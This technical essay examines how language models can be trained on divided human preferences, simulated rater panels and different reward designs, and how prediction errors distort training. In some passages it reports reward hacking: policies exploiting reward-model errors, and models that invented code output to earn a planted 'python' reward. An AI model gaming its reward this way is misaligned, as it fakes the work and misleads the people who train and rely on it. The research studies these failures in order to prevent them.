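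This function treats all members alike and scores each reply separately, so it needs the distribution of scores for a reply but not the names behind them. A developer who cares about people who keep losing could instead apply the function to each member's average score over many conversations. Suppose 60 members accept only A and 40 accept only B. If the policy gives A with probability π, the first group's average score is π and the second group's is 1 − π. Welfare is highest when

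π/(1 − π) = (60/40)^(1/α).

At α = 1, the best policy gives A exactly 60 percent of the time. It approaches always giving A as α falls to 0, and an even split as α grows. This version of the welfare function can therefore make answering in proportion the best policy, whereas maximizing mean approval never does so here. α has the same effect as the penalty strength b under soft labels with equal starting odds, but the result doesn't depend on the starting model.

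The calculation requires knowing that the people who accept A are the ones who reject B. The share of people who accept each reply does not show this. If the same 40 people accepted both replies, they would be satisfied with either one, so mixing the replies would not help them.

### Keeping, averaging and discarding ratings

Ali and colleagues compared several ways of handling disagreement using ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Participants rated 1,761 replies to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity, giving 27,375 ratings. An average of 3.1 people rated each reply. The replies came from a model without safety training, so that participants would see a range of problems.

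The researchers trained seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on the toxicity ratings. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of preferred and rejected replies without a separate reward model. GPT-4o-mini then scored the toxicity of the trained models' replies from 0 to 1.

| Ratings used for training | Number of labels | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
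| All ratings | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average for each reply | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Majority for each reply | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| One rater for each reply | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Only replies with full agreement | about 260 | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues emphasise that keeping all the ratings reduced toxicity 53 percent more than majority voting did, and conclude that disagreement carries useful information. But it also provided about three times as many labels. Requiring full agreement left even fewer, for only about 260 replies, because raters disagreed about roughly 85 percent of replies. The researchers equalised the number of ratings when they compared demographic groups, but don't describe doing so for this comparison. The poor result with full agreement may therefore come mostly from a lack of data.

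Comparing averaging with majority voting is fairer because both give one label per reply, though the number of training pairs made from those labels could still differ. Averaging did much better than majority voting and was statistically similar to keeping every rating. An average shows how toxic people found a reply overall but not how their ratings were split. The experiment therefore supports using mean scores instead of majority labels, but gives little evidence that the policy benefits from more detailed labels.

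The experiment also did not test whether the raters would have approved of the new replies, so lower toxicity doesn't show that the models represented the raters better. A model could become less toxic by giving every user the same bland reply. The training method affected toxicity more than the handling of disagreement did. When the researchers trained for low toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159 and GRPO by only 0.020.

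### Predicting a spread of rewards

A reward model can predict the range of scores that different people would give a reply, rather than a single score. Siththaranjan and colleagues called their 2024 version distributional preference learning. Wang and colleagues describe one form that predicts a mean and a variance for each reply and assumes that scores follow a bell curve. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues trained distributional models on all the annotators' labels and tested whether they could distinguish pairs of replies that annotators disagreed on from pairs they agreed on. Their models improved on standard reward models by 0.16 on AUROC, the probability of giving a higher disagreement score to a random disputed pair than to a random agreed one.

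If reply y has mean m(y) and standard deviation s(y), the bell-curve model predicts

Pr(A preferred to B) = Φ{[m(A) − m(B)] / √[s(A)² + s(B)²]},

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Fang and colleagues point out that comparisons alone cannot determine these numbers. With means of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 2, the formula predicts that 64 percent of people prefer A. Doubling every mean and standard deviation gives the same answer. A developer therefore cannot tell from the comparisons whether a large predicted variance reflects strong disagreement or just a stretched scale.

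They prove that two extra labels per reply, called anchors, are enough to fix the scale. One records whether the reply exceeds a low threshold, and the other whether it exceeds a high one. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and a reply has an 84 percent chance of exceeding 0 and a 50 percent chance of exceeding 1. On a bell curve, the mean is then 1 and 0 lies one standard deviation below it, so the standard deviation is also 1.

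Fang and colleagues trained models with anchors on four datasets where annotators or AI judges disagreed. They then trained a small policy using reward models trained on MultiPref, and scored the results with a separate reward model. Policies trained with majority labels or an ordinary bell-curve model soon got worse because they learned to exploit errors in the reward. Those trained with anchors improved or held steady. However, the anchor labels came from other reward models and AI judges instead of repeated human ratings, so the predicted variance may partly reflect those judges. The final scores, which also came from a reward model, cannot show whether people with minority views were better off.

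A bell curve has one peak, so it can't describe reply A in the earlier example, which gets 1.0 from 60 members and 0 from 40. Wang and colleagues' diffusion reward model can produce a distribution with several peaks. It gradually turns random noise into a score that is plausible for the given prompt and reply. Repeating this 32 times gives a sample of scores.

The researchers compared these samples with repeated human ratings, from 0 to 4, of replies in HelpSteer2. For helpfulness, the samples' average Wasserstein distance from the human ratings was 0.804, compared with 1.030 for a baseline that predicted the same overall distribution for every reply. For correctness, the model beat this baseline on Wasserstein distance but did slightly worse on two other measures. Its samples had separate peaks for 63 percent of replies that received both low and high helpfulness ratings, but also for 38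 percent of replies whose ratings differed by at most one point. The peaks therefore don't reliably show that people disagree about a particular reply.

Wang and colleagues trained a policy that did better on two tests of chat ability than policies trained with two ordinary reward models. But they used the average of the sampled scores as the reward. Averaging has the same optimum as rewarding the policy with one random sample at a time, by the equality derived earlier. The improvement may therefore come from more accurate averages, since the policy never received information about disagreement.

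A developer could penalise divisive replies by subtracting part of the standard deviation from the mean. Subtracting 0.4 standard deviations gives 0.40 for reply A and 0.64 for reply B, a much wider gap than the one between their means. Wang and colleagues tried this when choosing the best of several existing replies. With 32 candidates, average accuracy on a set of mostly technical tasks rose only from 57.6 to 57.8 percent. However, tasks with correct answers are a poor test of this method, because it would matter most on prompts where people want different things.

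### Several reward models instead of one

Halpern and colleagues propose keeping a small set of reward models that disagree with each other. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of replies, the weighted share of reward models preferring one reply matches the share of people who prefer it. In symbols, if reward model j has weight w(j), then

Σ w(j) × 1[r(j, A) > r(j, B)] = share of people preferring A to B,

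where the bracketed term counts as 1 when the inequality is true and 0 otherwise. Two reward models with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and opposite rankings would match the 60 to 40 split exactly. The developer would train a separate policy on each and choose between the policies at random, using the same weights. Even if each policy always gave its favourite reply, users would receive A 60 percent of the time. The split survives because it lies in the weights, which reward training does not change.

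The method needs the distribution of preferences for each pair, but it neither needs nor can recover the annotators' identities. As with cases D and E, the shares on two prompts don't show whether the same people are in the minority both times. Halpern and colleagues note that infinitely many mixtures of preferences can produce the same comparisons, and they aim only to find one that fits. A developer should therefore not claim that a reward model in the set represents a real group. If a user picks one of the resulting policies for its answers on one subject, it may express views on another subject that few people hold alongside the first.

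The number of reward models needed does not grow with the population. Copying the preferences of 25 randomly chosen people would give a typical error of at most 10 percentage points for a pair, by the earlier formula for small panels. Halpern and colleagues use a sampling argument to prove that a small set of models always exists, but they show that finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally hard even for one prompt.

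In practice, the researchers trained reward models one at a time, with each new one correcting the errors of the earlier ones. They tested the method on four datasets, three with human annotators and one with scores from models. Two to four reward models matched the observed shares better than any single reward model could when counted as a full vote for its preferred reply. For a 60 to 40 split, a single full vote has a squared error of at least 0.16. But a single Bradley-Terry model with a reward gap of 0.41 also predicts the 60 percent share correctly, so the comparison does not show that several reward models predict shares better than one trained on soft labels. The main advantage of using several should appear when policies train on them. The researchers did not test this directly and instead used each reward model to rank existing replies.

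They also acknowledge that matching pairs does not guarantee the right share of first choices among three or more replies. They show that a developer can remove reward models that disagree unusually often with the population and lose only a limited amount of calibration. This could remove extreme views, but it could also remove a small group's reasonable objections, because the test measures only how often a reward model disagrees.

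### Rewarding a reply for covering several views

All the routes so far reward a reply for how much people like it. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Fu, Son and Bogunovic, 2026) instead rewards a reply for the number of different views it presents. A policy can then settle on a single reply without losing the minority's view, if that reply contains it.

Their training data pair social situations with at least five perspectives each. The reward is

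R = a × coverage + c × uniqueness + format,

where a and c are weights. Coverage is the fraction of the listed perspectives that appear in the reply. Uniqueness is the fraction of the reply's own perspectives that remain after merging near-duplicates, and a small format score rewards a consistent layout. If the list for the grandmother's message contained five views and the reply presented three of them plus a reworded copy of one, its coverage would be 3/5 and its uniqueness 3/4.

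A language model fine-tuned to measure similarity matches sentences in a reply to the listed perspectives. In an early version, several sentences could match the same perspective because they shared wording from the prompt. Fu and colleagues therefore masked common words from the prompt and allowed each perspective to match only once.

The researchers trained small models with GRPO and used a separate model to check whether the replies expressed the listed perspectives. After training, a three-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 46.7 on average, compared with 27.2 for the untrained model when it was explicitly told to present several perspectives. On a related accuracy measure, the trained model scored 37 percent higher, in relative terms, than OpenAI's much larger open-weight GPT-OSS 20B.

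The policy can only learn to cover views that are on the list. Here, a model had generated most of the views and people had reviewed them, so replies could score high without covering what a particular panel believes. Reasons collected from panel members would make a better list. The reward also gives every view equal credit, whether 60 percent of people hold it or 2 percent. A developer could weight the views by their predicted support or exclude those with little. If four views had 60, 25, 10 and 5 percent support, a reply covering the two most common would earn 0.85 for coverage with these weights and 0.5 without them.

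## Which prediction errors matter most for training

Suppose a simulated panel mispredicts 25 of its 100 members' verdicts on the daughter's letter, which 60 members really accept. If the mistakes fall at random, about 15 affect people who accept the letter and 10 affect people who object. Predicted support is then

60 − 15 + 10 = 55 percent.

The majority remains, but its margin has fallen from ten points to five. Chance shifts the margin by about four points in a panel this size, so the majority would still disappear about one time in eight.

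Another model mispredicts 30 percent of the people who accept the letter but only 10 percent of those who object. It makes 18 + 4 = 22 mistakes, three fewer than before, but predicted support is

60 − 18 + 4 = 46 percent,

and the decision flips. The direction and pattern of errors can therefore matter more than the error rate.

The same is true when a policy learns from predicted approval. If every verdict has the same chance e of being wrong, a reply with true support p gets an average predicted support of

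1/2 + (1 − 2e)(p − 1/2).

When e is 1/4, every reply's distance from 50 percent halves. The table compares this error with two others for three replies to the same prompt.

| | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True support | 80% | 70% | 40% | – |
| A quarter of verdicts wrong at random | 65% | 60% | 45% | 10 points |
| Ten points too high for every reply | 90% | 80% | 50% | 10 points |
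| Fifteen points too high for Reply 2 | 80% | 85% | 40% | 5 points |

The last row has the smallest average error, but it is the only one in which the wrong reply scores highest. Random mistakes shrink the gaps between rewards. If training includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, halving the gaps has the same effect as doubling the penalty, so a developer can compensate by halving the penalty. Adding ten points to every reply's predicted approval has no effect on a policy trained on mean approval, because training responds to differences between replies. It could still make a majority reward wrong by lifting a reply from 45 to 55 percent.

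### Errors that members share

Individual mistakes cancel in a total only if they are largely independent. One model usually makes all the predictions in a simulated panel, so if it overlooks a reason to object to the letter, it will probably mispredict many objectors at once. When n errors have equal variance and an average correlation of r, their mean varies as much as the mean of

n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

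independent errors. For 32 members and r = 0.3, this effective size is 32/10.3, or about three. More members hardly help, because the effective size can never exceed 1/r, which is 3.3 here. In the example with random mistakes in a quarter of verdicts, a correlation of 0.3 would raise the typical chance variation in predicted support from four points to 24.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine language models from seven model families. The models labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences that 100 people had also labelled, and an answer counted as wrong if it differed from the most common human label. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which gives an effective size of 2.2. A majority vote of the nine was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single model. When all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9 percent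 of items, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

Some of that correlation comes from the items, because ambiguous sentences divide any group of judges. Kohli also drew ten human labels per item at random and estimated effective sizes of only 4.0 to 5.8 across three datasets. Although those labels were drawn independently, they also differed from the majority label mostly on the same ambiguous items, which the formula counts as shared error.

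Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, avoid this problem by comparing a panel of models with people directly. If h(k) is the share of people choosing label k, one random person's label misses the human distribution by an expected squared error of

1 − Σ h(k)²,

and the pooled labels of m random people miss it by 1/m of that. The panel is worth the number of people whose pooled labels would have the same squared error as its own. On three language tasks, 32 models were worth 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 people. A separate panel of 32 models judging the toxicity of online comments was worth 1.5. Extrapolating to an unlimited number of similar models raised the figures for the language tasks to only 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7.

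The earlier formula gives 2.0 to 2.2 people for the same answers on the language tasks. The results look similar, but the formula uses only the correlation between right-or-wrong errors, so it would give two panels the same size even if one were much further from human opinion. Li and colleagues' measure depends on how large the errors are and also counts a lean that all the judges share on every item, which a correlation ignores. Their third measure, based on how varied the judges' errors are, gives 4.2 to 6.5 people, but a panel can make varied errors and still be far from the human distribution.

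The two predictions that opened this section can be compared with samples of people. For a 60 to 40 split, using one random person's answer as the prediction gives an expected squared error of 1 − (0.36 + 0.16) = 0.48. A prediction of 55 percent has a squared error of 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005, which is typical of a sample of 96 people. A prediction of 46 percent has a squared error of 0.039, typical of a sample of 12.

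*What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applied the same kind of measure to 16 models' predictions of 961 survey results. The best model was worth 23 random respondents. If the models' errors had been unrelated, all 16 together would have been worth 207, but the best combination reached only 25. When the best model missed by more than five percentage points, the second-best missed in the same direction 93 percent of the time. A builder therefore cannot check one model's predictions against another's. These sizes depend on the definition used. Bang and colleagues got roughly half as many respondents when they applied a measure based on the reliability of confidence intervals, from *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025), to their data.

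A builder can also use shared errors to correct predictions. Suppose a model predicts 70 percent support for one reply and 65 percent for a similar one, and a real panel gives the first reply 60 percent. If the model overestimates both by the same amount, a better estimate for the second is 55 percent. Bang and colleagues found that real answers helped much more than extra models did. On questions from a weekly American poll, the strongest model by itself was worth 31 respondents, and adding twelve other models raised that to 33. With real results from half of the same survey in its prompt, the strongest model was worth about 50.

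### Close decisions

Under a majority reward, an error matters only if it moves predicted support across the threshold. A model worth 23 people has a typical error of about ten points on a yes-or-no case that splits 60 to 40. If its errors follow a bell curve with that spread, the results are:

| True support | Chance of predicting the wrong majority | Average loss of support |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 42% | 1.7 points |
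| 60% | 16% | 3.2 points |
| 75% | 0.6% | 0.3 points |
| 95% | almost none | almost none |

The last column is the chance of a wrong decision multiplied by the support lost when it happens. Reversals are most common at 52 percent, but the expected loss of support is larger at 60 percent because each reversal goes against more people. A developer who has promised to follow the panel's vote should care most about the chance of a reversal, while one who wants to satisfy as many people as possible should care most about the expected loss.

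A majority reward drops from 1 to 0 when predicted support falls from 51 to 49 percent, because it ignores the margin. A developer can avoid this by rewarding the predicted share, or by sending cases with a small predicted margin to a real panel. Even large predicted margins aren't completely reliable, because real errors don't follow a regular bell curve. In the survey study by Bang and colleagues, the worst tenth of questions accounted for half of the best model's squared error.

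### Errors concentrated in one group

Suppose ten of the 100 panel members care for an elderly parent and only one of the ten accepts the daughter's letter, while 59 of the other 90 accept it. A model that gives the carers generic predictions might count seven of them as accepting. Its overall prediction would be 66 percent, only six points too high, but its prediction for carers would be 70 percent, which is 60 points too high.

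The six prediction mistakes raise a reward based on mean approval from 0.60 to 0.66. They raise a reward based on the worst-off group's approval from 0.10 to 0.66, because the other 90 members now appear to be the less satisfied group. If the six mistakes had been about those 90 members instead, the worst-off reward would have stayed at 0.10.

Models tend to make larger errors for some populations than for others. The best model tested by Bang and colleagues was as accurate as a sample of 23 respondents overall, but only as accurate as 13 to 17 respondents on each of three survey collections covering populations with less presence online, including surveys from Africa and Latin America. For groups within the United States, such as supporters of one party, it was as accurate as a sample of 27 group members, which rose to 163 when its prompt included the real result for the whole population.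 A builder who cannot recruit many people from every group can therefore improve the group predictions by measuring the whole population's answers accurately and adding them to the prompt, although this evidence comes mainly from one pollster's political questions.

A reward based on the group with the lowest predicted approval also picks out the group whose approval the model underestimates most. If ten groups all have 60 percent support and each prediction has an independent error of about ten points, the lowest prediction will average about 45 percent. Training would then adjust the policy in response to a difference between groups that is only prediction error.

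### False unanimity on divided cases

If 60 of 100 members would accept the letter and a model predicts that all 100 would, the model still gets the majority right. A reward based on the majority is unaffected, but one based on mean approval rises from 0.6 to 1.0. If 85 percent of members would accept a reply that suggests talking to the father first, and the model predicts this correctly, a policy trained on mean approval will learn to give the less popular reply. A welfare function that gives extra weight to dissatisfied members fails too, because the model's predictions leave out the 40 who object.

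False unanimity can come from counting each member's most likely verdict, or from digital twins whose answers vary too little. In an extreme example from Wang and colleagues' study of digital twins, every twin gave the same answer in both versions of the Allais problem, a test about choices between gambles. People's choices differed between the versions by about half a standard deviation. If a simulated panel judged two replies this way, both would get the same reward, and the policy could not learn which one people preferred.

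### Approval predicted too high

Because training favours high-scoring replies, a policy drifts toward replies the model overrates, even if the errors average out to zero. Suppose a policy generates 16 replies, each with 60 percent true support, and the predictions have independent errors of about ten points. The highest prediction will average about 78 percent, 18 points above that reply's true support.

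*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) proves that errors in the two directions have different effects on best-of-N selection, in which a system generates N replies and returns one with the highest reward. Suppose 20 percent of replies are good, and a reward model accepts all of them but also accepts 10 percent of bad ones. These mistaken acceptances are false positives. The fraction of accepted replies that are good is

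0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 71 percent,

and generating more replies cannot raise it. Now suppose the reward model never accepts a bad reply but rejects half of the good ones, which are false negatives. There is an 81 percent chance of finding an accepted good reply among 16 attempts, and a 99.9 percent chance among 64.

Training experiments have had similar results. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on arithmetic problems and deliberately added errors to the program that rewarded correct answers.

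| Planted error | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Random wrong rewards at moderate rates | Slower, with a similar final result |
| Rejecting correct answers in a common format | Slower, with a similar final result |
| Accepting wrong answers close to the right number | Stopped improving too early |
| Accepting any answer containing "Certainly" | Stopped improving too early |
| Accepting any answer containing "python" | Fell to almost no correct answers |

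The models could add "Certainly" to otherwise sound reasoning, but to earn the reward for "python", they learned to write code and invent its output instead of using the reasoning that had worked. A simulated panel could cause similar problems. The policy can add a warm opening sentence to good advice if the panel overrates such openings, but it may stop giving advice if the panel overrates vague answers.

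The initial error rate did not predict the damage. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of accepted errors by accepting wrong answers on only one side of the right number, but training went worse than with the full range. They suggest that the one-sided reward pushed the models to overestimate or underestimate consistently. Using a correct checker at every tenth step repaired most of the harm in the runs that had stopped improving early, but preventing the collapse required using it at every second step. For a simulated panel, the equivalent would be to have real people judge the policy's latest replies throughout training.

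False negatives can harm training. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) reports that training settled at a lower level of performance when faulty tests rejected correct computer programs, and that accuracy dropped suddenly when tests passed incorrect ones. *TinyV* (2025) found that reducing false negatives in answer checking improved the training of reasoning models.

How often each error occurs also matters. *Which World-Model Errors Matter for Training Language Agents?* (2026) studied agents that learn from a model's predictions of whether their actions succeed. The agents scored 45.0 percent with uncorrected rewards, 60.5 percent when false successes were corrected and 52.5 percent when false failures were corrected. But false successes were 2.9 to 10.9 times as common as false failures, which may explain part of the larger gain. In a different environment, false failures were more common, with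 97 against 45 false successes. Correcting both errors gave 55.0 percent, less than correcting false successes alone, so the exact differences may be partly chance.

An underestimate does the most harm when it affects every reply that a particular group of people would accept. The policy can give another good reply if the model underrates only one, but if the model underrates every reply expressing traditional values, the policy may stop giving any of them.

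### Why a more accurate reward model can be a worse teacher

Developers usually measure a reward model's accuracy as the fraction of reply pairs it ranks correctly. Rewards of 0.61, 0.60 and 0.59 rank three replies in the same order as rewards of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, but they provide a much weaker signal for updating the policy.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved that this can make training arbitrarily slow. The proof uses reward variance, the average squared difference between a reply's reward and the policy's average reward. The time needed to improve by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to variance^(−1/3), so cutting the variance 1,000-fold makes this lower bound ten times longer.

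They then trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using a separate high-quality reward model in place of human judgment. Five ordinary reward models correctly ranked 59 to 66 percent of pairs of the policy's own replies and had reward variances of 0.31 to 0.63. A sixth ranked every pair correctly but had a variance of only 0.11, and it improved the policy more slowly than less accurate ones. Across all six, the policy's true improvement after one pass through the data correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy.

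Accuracy matters more as training continues. Razin and colleagues found that with less accurate reward models, true performance levelled off sooner and could fall as the policy exploited their errors. Random mistakes in a simulated panel mainly slow training down because they shrink the gaps between rewards, and halving every gap cuts the variance to a quarter. A developer can reverse a uniform halving by doubling the rewards, but scaling can't restore a difference that was lost because the panel wrongly predicted unanimous verdicts.

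The effect of an error also depends on what the policy already does. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, studied a simplified policy in which training pushes each reply up or down by

probability of the reply × (its reward − the average reward).

Suppose a policy gives a bland reply with 70 percent approval half the time, an excellent reply with 90 percent approval 1 percent of the time, and replies with 30 percent approval the rest of the time. The average reward is about 0.51. Training pushes the bland reply up by 0.5 × 0.19 and the excellent one by 0.01 × 0.39. The push on the bland reply is about 25 times as strong, so the policy can settle on it for a long time. Underestimating the bland reply's approval could then help the policy find the excellent one.

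Other errors make little difference, such as a wrong score for a reply that the policy almost never gives, or a score that is too high for a bad reply but still below the average reward. Shang and colleagues built a version of accuracy that ignores mistakes when the worse replies score below the policy's average. They used 13 reward models to train four language models, and the new measure usually predicted the true improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with that improvement stayed below 0.4. A developer should therefore also train a small policy on the simulated panel's rewards and ask real people to judge its replies.

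### What digital twins can replace

Wang and colleagues say that the usefulness of digital twins depends on the quantity a researcher wants to estimate. By their definition, twins can replace some human answers if a smaller human sample combined with twins gives a valid estimate at least as precise as one from the full human sample. The method averages the twins' answers and corrects for their average error, which the researcher measures on people who have also answered.

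The correction removes a constant bias, but how much it improves precision depends on the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers within each version of a question. If that correlation is ρ, the correction can reduce the variance of the estimate by at most a fraction ρ². Replacing a tenth of a human sample without losing precision would require ρ² to exceed 0.1, or a correlation above about 0.32.

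Across the 12 reconstructed behavioural studies, the median correlation was 0.028 and the highest was 0.26. The twins could not make up for a missing tenth of the original sample in any of the studies. The table shows three of these studies, with each effect measured as the difference between the average answers to two versions of a question, in standard deviations.

| Study | Effect among people | Effect among twins | Correlation between people and twins |
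|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.003 |
| Proportion dominance | 0.22 | −0.04 | 0.26 |
| Sunk cost | −0.62 | 0.91 | 0.00 |

The difference in answers between two versions of a question is similar to the difference in approval between two replies. Twins like those in the framing study could provide a useful reward based on mean approval, but they would barely predict which users prefer which reply. In the proportion dominance study, the twins' answers held some information about individuals, but the average effect was slightly backwards. The twins in the sunk cost study would fail to predict either individual preferences or the average effect. In four of the 12 studies, the twins' effect had the opposite sign to the human effect, an error that would train a policy toward the less popular reply.

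These twins used GPT-4.1-mini, an older model. Wang and colleagues also tested newer models on how American partisans think the other party sees them, a subject where knowing a person's party should help prediction. GPT-5.4 misestimated the size of the human effects by 23 points on average, compared with 45 for GPT-4.1-mini, but its predictions correlated with individual answers at only 0.22, up from 0.19. Adjusting the predictions with real answers could correct much of the average error, but the combined estimate was not reliably more precise than one from human answers alone. By the same logic, a builder can correct predicted mean approval with a modest number of real verdicts, but needs a model with more information about each panel member to personalise rewards.

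### Matching the errors to the reward

A builder can use the table below to decide which errors to test for first.

| Reward design | Errors it tolerates | Errors that ruin it |
|---|---|---|
| Majority decision | A wrong margin, including false unanimity on the winning side, because only the side of the threshold affects the reward | A consistent lean on close cases, because a small shift reverses the reward |
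| Mean approval | Independent mistakes about members, because they mostly cancel, and an equal shift for every reply, because the gaps stay the same | Approval predicted too high for one kind of reply, because the policy learns to produce more of it |
| Worst-off group's approval | Modest errors about groups that are clearly better off, because their scores do not set the reward | Generic predictions for a small group, because they hide the objections that should lower the reward |
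| Matching the distribution | Mix-ups about which member holds which view, because the shares stay the same | False unanimity, because the policy copies the predicted shares and drops the minority's answer |
| Personalised | Scores that are too high or low by the same amount for all of one user's replies, because training compares that user's replies with each other | The same generic prediction for everyone, because users with different views then get the same reply |
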